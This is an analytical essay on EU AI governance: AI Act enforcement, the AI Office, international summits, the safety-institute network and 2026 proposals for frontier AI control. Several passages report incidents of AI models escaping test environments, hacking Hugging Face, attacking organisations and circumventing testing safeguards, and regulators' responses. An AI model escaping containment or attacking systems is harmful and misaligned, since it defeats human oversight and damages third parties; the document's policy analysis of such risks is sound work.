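The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for another year. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on the Scientific Panel's alerts in the meantime. The Commission also promised to treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

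The first big test of the rules came just before the Commission gained its full powers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. By 1 August the Commission was in talks with both companies, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

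The AI Office sent formal requests for information after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, outside evaluation and how the providers monitor people's use of the models. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that its questions included how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

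It is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. A Commission official, speaking anonymously, accepted that the office would not police testing as such, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such a model to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

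The comparison is sensible as policy, because an exemption for research makes little sense once an experiment reaches systems outside the company. The legal argument is weaker, since the exemption ends when a company places a model on the market or puts it into service, and an escape is hard to describe as either. The case against OpenAI also looks stronger than the others, since the breach at Hugging Face affected customers in the EU, while the Commission was still asking whether the other attacks had reached any organisation there. Either way, the Commission's position goes well beyond regulating only the use of AI, because the conduct in question took place inside the companies that made the models, before any customer was involved.

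Virkkunen maintained that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported. Voss, one of the protesters of 2025, said their enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. Both could be right, because even good rules need people to enforce them. The AI Office's safety unit has just over 40 staff. Most have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and the EU's cybersecurity agency also provides support, according to Agence Europe. The team is capable but small for checking the work of every company at the frontier. The main weakness, according to an open letter from three civil society groups that the AI researcher Stuart Russell also signed, is that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The EU therefore needs the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

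In early December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays Bloomberg's account that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, and that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That theory would extend the Act further into companies' internal research than the argument about escapes would. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

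## What he wants from summits and international bodies

The AI Act reaches companies only through the EU market, so the EU needs other governments if it wants to influence AI elsewhere. At the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in June 2025, Heikkilä described international engagement as a third pillar, beside regulation and support for innovation, because many of AI's challenges "know no boundaries". According to the IGF captions, the EU takes part in so many discussions both to promote its goals, above all a global level playing field for "trustworthy human centric AI", and to ensure that international declarations don't conflict with its strategy or its law.

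Every government promotes its goals at summits, but the EU legislated early, so it also has a law to protect, which is a less common reason to attend. If the EU signed a text that favoured purely voluntary rules, for example, companies could quote it against the Act. If Heikkilä and his colleagues have done their work well, a declaration the EU signs contains nothing that the Act rules out, and perhaps little that it doesn't already require. The EU's signature is therefore weak evidence that a declaration changed anything in Europe.

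### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, was about safety. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's summary, *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, 29 governments, including the EU, the United States and China, signed a declaration committing them to AI that is safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. A smaller group, with the EU but without China, also met leading AI companies to discuss safety testing, according to the chair's statement in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Commission President von der Leyen spoke for the EU. In her prepared text, *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023), she said that machines could now "act intelligently" and that this made their safety much more complex.

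Heikkilä named the Seoul, Paris and India summits in his 2025 remarks but left out Bletchley, and searches found no separate statement by him about that summit. The omission probably means little, since he was listing the EU's activities quickly and from memory.

Governments agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to define risk thresholds, according to the Council of the European Union's *Timeline international summits addressing artificial intelligence*. About 16 companies also promised to identify the risks they considered intolerable and plan how to manage them. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described these promises on Heikkilä's Geneva panel, according to Digital Watch. A Seoul threshold is supposed to mark the point at which a model is too dangerous, while the AI Act's compute threshold only determines which models need closer examination.

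The EU backed the Seoul agreements, which did not conflict with its own law. Signatories to the Code of Practice, published a year later, commit to much the same thing as the companies had promised at Seoul. Of the four summits, Seoul is the best example of what Heikkilä says the EU wants, an international commitment consistent with European rules.

Signatories of the joint statement at the Paris summit in February 2025 called for a global dialogue on AI governance and warned against market concentration, according to Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. The EU, China and India supported the statement, but the United States and Britain did not. The US vice-president, JD Vance, had criticised excessive regulation that week, and a spokesperson for the British prime minister said the initiative was not in Britain's interest, according to the European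 Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*. The think tank asked in its title whether the world was saying goodbye to global AI safety. RUSI, a British defence institute, accused the summit of "boosterism" in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* and said it had revealed deep fractures.

The Commission presented the Paris summit as a continuation of earlier ones rather than a retreat. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, von der Leyen (2025) called it the third summit on AI safety, but said that earlier meetings had laid the groundwork and that this one was "focused on action". The European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen participates in AI Action Summit* describes the aim as an ethical approach that lets innovation flourish.

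The critics are right that the summit had moved far from Bletchley's agenda. Their complaint applies less to the EU, because experts were drafting the Code's rules on loss of control and biological weapons at the time. Countries without a law like the AI Act lost more when the summits turned to other subjects.

That turn continued in New Delhi in February 2026, where Virkkunen said that the next phase of governance must go beyond safety debates to access, interoperability and real-world impact (Mukul, *Rules are necessary for AI, but they must support innovation*). Eight months later, after that summer's laboratory incidents, she was stressing human control. Searches did not find the New Delhi declaration, so it is unclear what the EU accepted there on risk. Heikkilä's only dated comments on the New Delhi summit were made before it. He said that the EU would be involved, and his only assessment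 of Seoul and Paris was that the EU had taken an active part.

### The AI Office among the safety institutes

The Seoul summit led to a network of AI safety institutes, which ten members launched in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) covers "government mandated offices" as well as institutes, which allows the EU's AI Office to take part. For the first meeting, the European Commission announced a prototype of a joint testing exercise and a joint statement on how to assess the risks of advanced systems.

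In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex noted the removal of "safety" in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the new name reflected long-term priorities, and announced Britain as the coordinator.

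The network has continued much of its earlier work under its new name. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first joint guidance, which is for outside organisations that test models. It covers how to define the purpose of a test, choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full ability and keep results comparable. This matters because two testers can reach different conclusions about the same model if one gives it better tools or more attempts. However, agreeing on how to test models doesn't settle which results should stop a release.

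In 2024, Heikkilä said the AI Office had a wider scope than such institutes, but the ITU rapporteur's summary doesn't record whether he thought this made its safety work better. There is a good argument that it does, based more on the office's enforcement powers than on its funding of research. An institute that finds a dangerous capability may have to rely on persuasion, while the AI Office can demand information and, where necessary, access to the model, according to Agence Europe.

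A drawback of those powers is that a company may be more open with scientists than with an office that can fine it. They also complicate cooperation. *Looking ahead* (2025), an Oxford paper on how the AI Office and the British institute could work together, proposes sharing evaluation tools and risk-monitoring results but holding back sensitive findings and proprietary information.

Another worry is that the office both promotes and regulates AI. Its director sees the two roles as complementary, which is reasonable as long as safer products are also easier to sell. That view would be harder to maintain if the office had to act against a European developer it was helping to grow.

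A broad remit probably helps safety work more than it weakens it. The staff who fund robotics research would not have tested frontier models anyway, and the safety unit's main problem is that it is too small.

### The call for fewer forums

Heikkilä's most distinctive view on international governance is that there are too many forums for discussing it. In June 2025 he called the landscape "almost chaotic" in some respects and said that the growing number of initiatives was "not necessarily sustainable in the long run". Two weeks later in Geneva, he explained that each initiative can burden developers with its own monitoring and reporting requirements. He thought streamlining would take more than a year.

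The number of initiatives supports his view. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) refers to an annex listing some 40 multilateral ones. As an example of progress, he cited the merger of the Global Partnership on AI, which governments launched in 2020, into an integrated partnership with the OECD. The two had overlapping groups of experts, and he said the merged partnership had a better sense of purpose.

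He also thought the forums agreed more than their number suggested. Many of them take a risk-based approach, he said, including some summit statements and the G7's Hiroshima Process, which produced principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers. This is true, but their approaches differ greatly. The AI Act mostly sorts systems by their use, and national authorities enforce the rules. The companies at Seoul looked at what a model could do and set their own limits. Governments can all endorse a "risk-based approach" and still disagree about who should check the risk and what should happen when it is too high.

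In Geneva, Heikkilä said that trust depends on knowing whether measures were put into practice and how effective they were, for voluntary approaches as well as laws. This is in tension with his wish for less reporting, because somebody has to collect that information. A single common report could satisfy both wishes, and the Hiroshima Process has tried one. Twenty companies' reports appeared on the OECD's website in April 2025, but Yoichi Iida, who moderated the IGF panel, admitted that they were "a little bit difficult to read and understand".

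Heikkilä was also sceptical about the IGF, where he was speaking. Iida had just said that it should be a place to discuss AI governance as well as internet governance. When the audience member asked how the two compare, Heikkilä recalled hearing two days earlier that internet governance suits AI because AI is on the internet. His reply about robots and vehicles shows that internet rules can't cover all of AI. The internet's way of making decisions, with companies and civil society in the room, could still be a good model, and he allowed that AI governance might take "some inspiration" from it. Ansgar Koene of the consultancy EY made a better case for treating the two separately when he said that the risk from AI depends on how it is used, while the internet is more uniform.

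Meta's Melinda Claybaugh, another panellist, shared Heikkilä's complaint about proliferation and also wanted less focus on frontier risk. She hoped to connect existing frameworks before anyone wrote more principles, and suggested a common library of tests and benchmarks. But her agreement with Heikkilä has limits, because a global company benefits if countries converge on light rules, whereas the Commission would like them to converge on rules close to its own.

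Abhishek Singh, of India's electronics and IT ministry, was more concerned about who has the computing power. He said a few companies and countries hold the real power in AI. India was offering its researchers advanced chips for less than a dollar an hour, according to the session report for the second IGF transcript, and Singh wanted a similar scheme for low- and middle-income countries. He also asked for help building regulators' capacity to test AI, because governments need to be able to check whether products meet their rules.

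Reducing the number of forums could leave countries in that position with fewer seats. The merged partnership with the OECD had 44 members in 2025, only six from outside the OECD. Heikkilä expected its membership to grow, but most of the world's governments were not in it. Their absence is the best argument for giving the United Nations a role, even if that causes some duplication.

### The new bodies of 2026

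Heikkilä accepted that argument at least in part. He supported the UN's independent scientific panel on AI, which came out of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that UN members reached in September 2024. He called the panel "quite a crucial component" of the compact. He was more cautious about the accompanying Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which he wanted held alongside existing UN events so that it didn't duplicate other efforts.

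The UN did roughly that. According to the EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), the first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, the same week as the ITU's AI for Good summit, where the EU also promoted the panel's work.

Roberto Viola, who heads the Commission department that contains the AI Office, spoke for the EU. In the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), he says that political debate is outpacing the evidence and that the panel must work free of outside pressure. He also says there will be "no adoption without trust in the technology". This is nearly the same as Heikkilä's line from 2024, which is further evidence that the argument is the Commission's.

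The UN panel still overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, since both summarise research for governments. Having two could be worthwhile, because the panel answers to countries that were not at Bletchley and the report can concentrate on general-purpose AI. Heikkilä has advised on the report and welcomed the panel, but he does not appear to have explained how they should divide the work.

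Finland and Norway posed a larger test of his call for streamlining on 21 September 2026, when they published an appeal to other governments. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites AI systems that had circumvented testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. About 30 countries, including Canada and South Africa, had signed by 2 November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

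A new body would add to the many that already exist, but Heikkilä objected to duplication, and this one might not duplicate much. The network of institutes compares methods and the UN panel reviews evidence, but neither can make a company submit a model for testing.

His other concern, whether the proposal fits the EU's own law, is harder to settle. If mandatory testing means only that companies must carry out tests, EU law already requires this for the most capable models. But if it comes to mean that outsiders must test a model before release, the Commission will have supported something stricter than the Act, which leaves that testing to providers.

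Any such body would also need the United States to take part, since OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. The US government opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation, and President Trump has dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax", according to Uuk. Virkkunen answered that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on, and promised to keep seeking an agreement. Heikkilä makes the same argument about trust, but there is little sign that it has persuaded the US government. Virkkunen's call for closer cooperation between national safety organisations is more achievable, since the United States already belongs to their network.

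More initiatives followed within weeks. On 9 November, governments, researchers and AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, 2026). On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and disclosure of risks and incidents (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

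Searches found no comment by Heikkilä on any of these proposals. The proposals seem likely to produce the problem he described in Geneva. A company whose model escapes from a test could have to report to the AI Office under the Act, warn other governments under the Paris pledge and make a disclosure under the compact, perhaps with a different definition of a serious incident in each. But Burnham plans to negotiate the compact through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, so governments would at least not need another forum.
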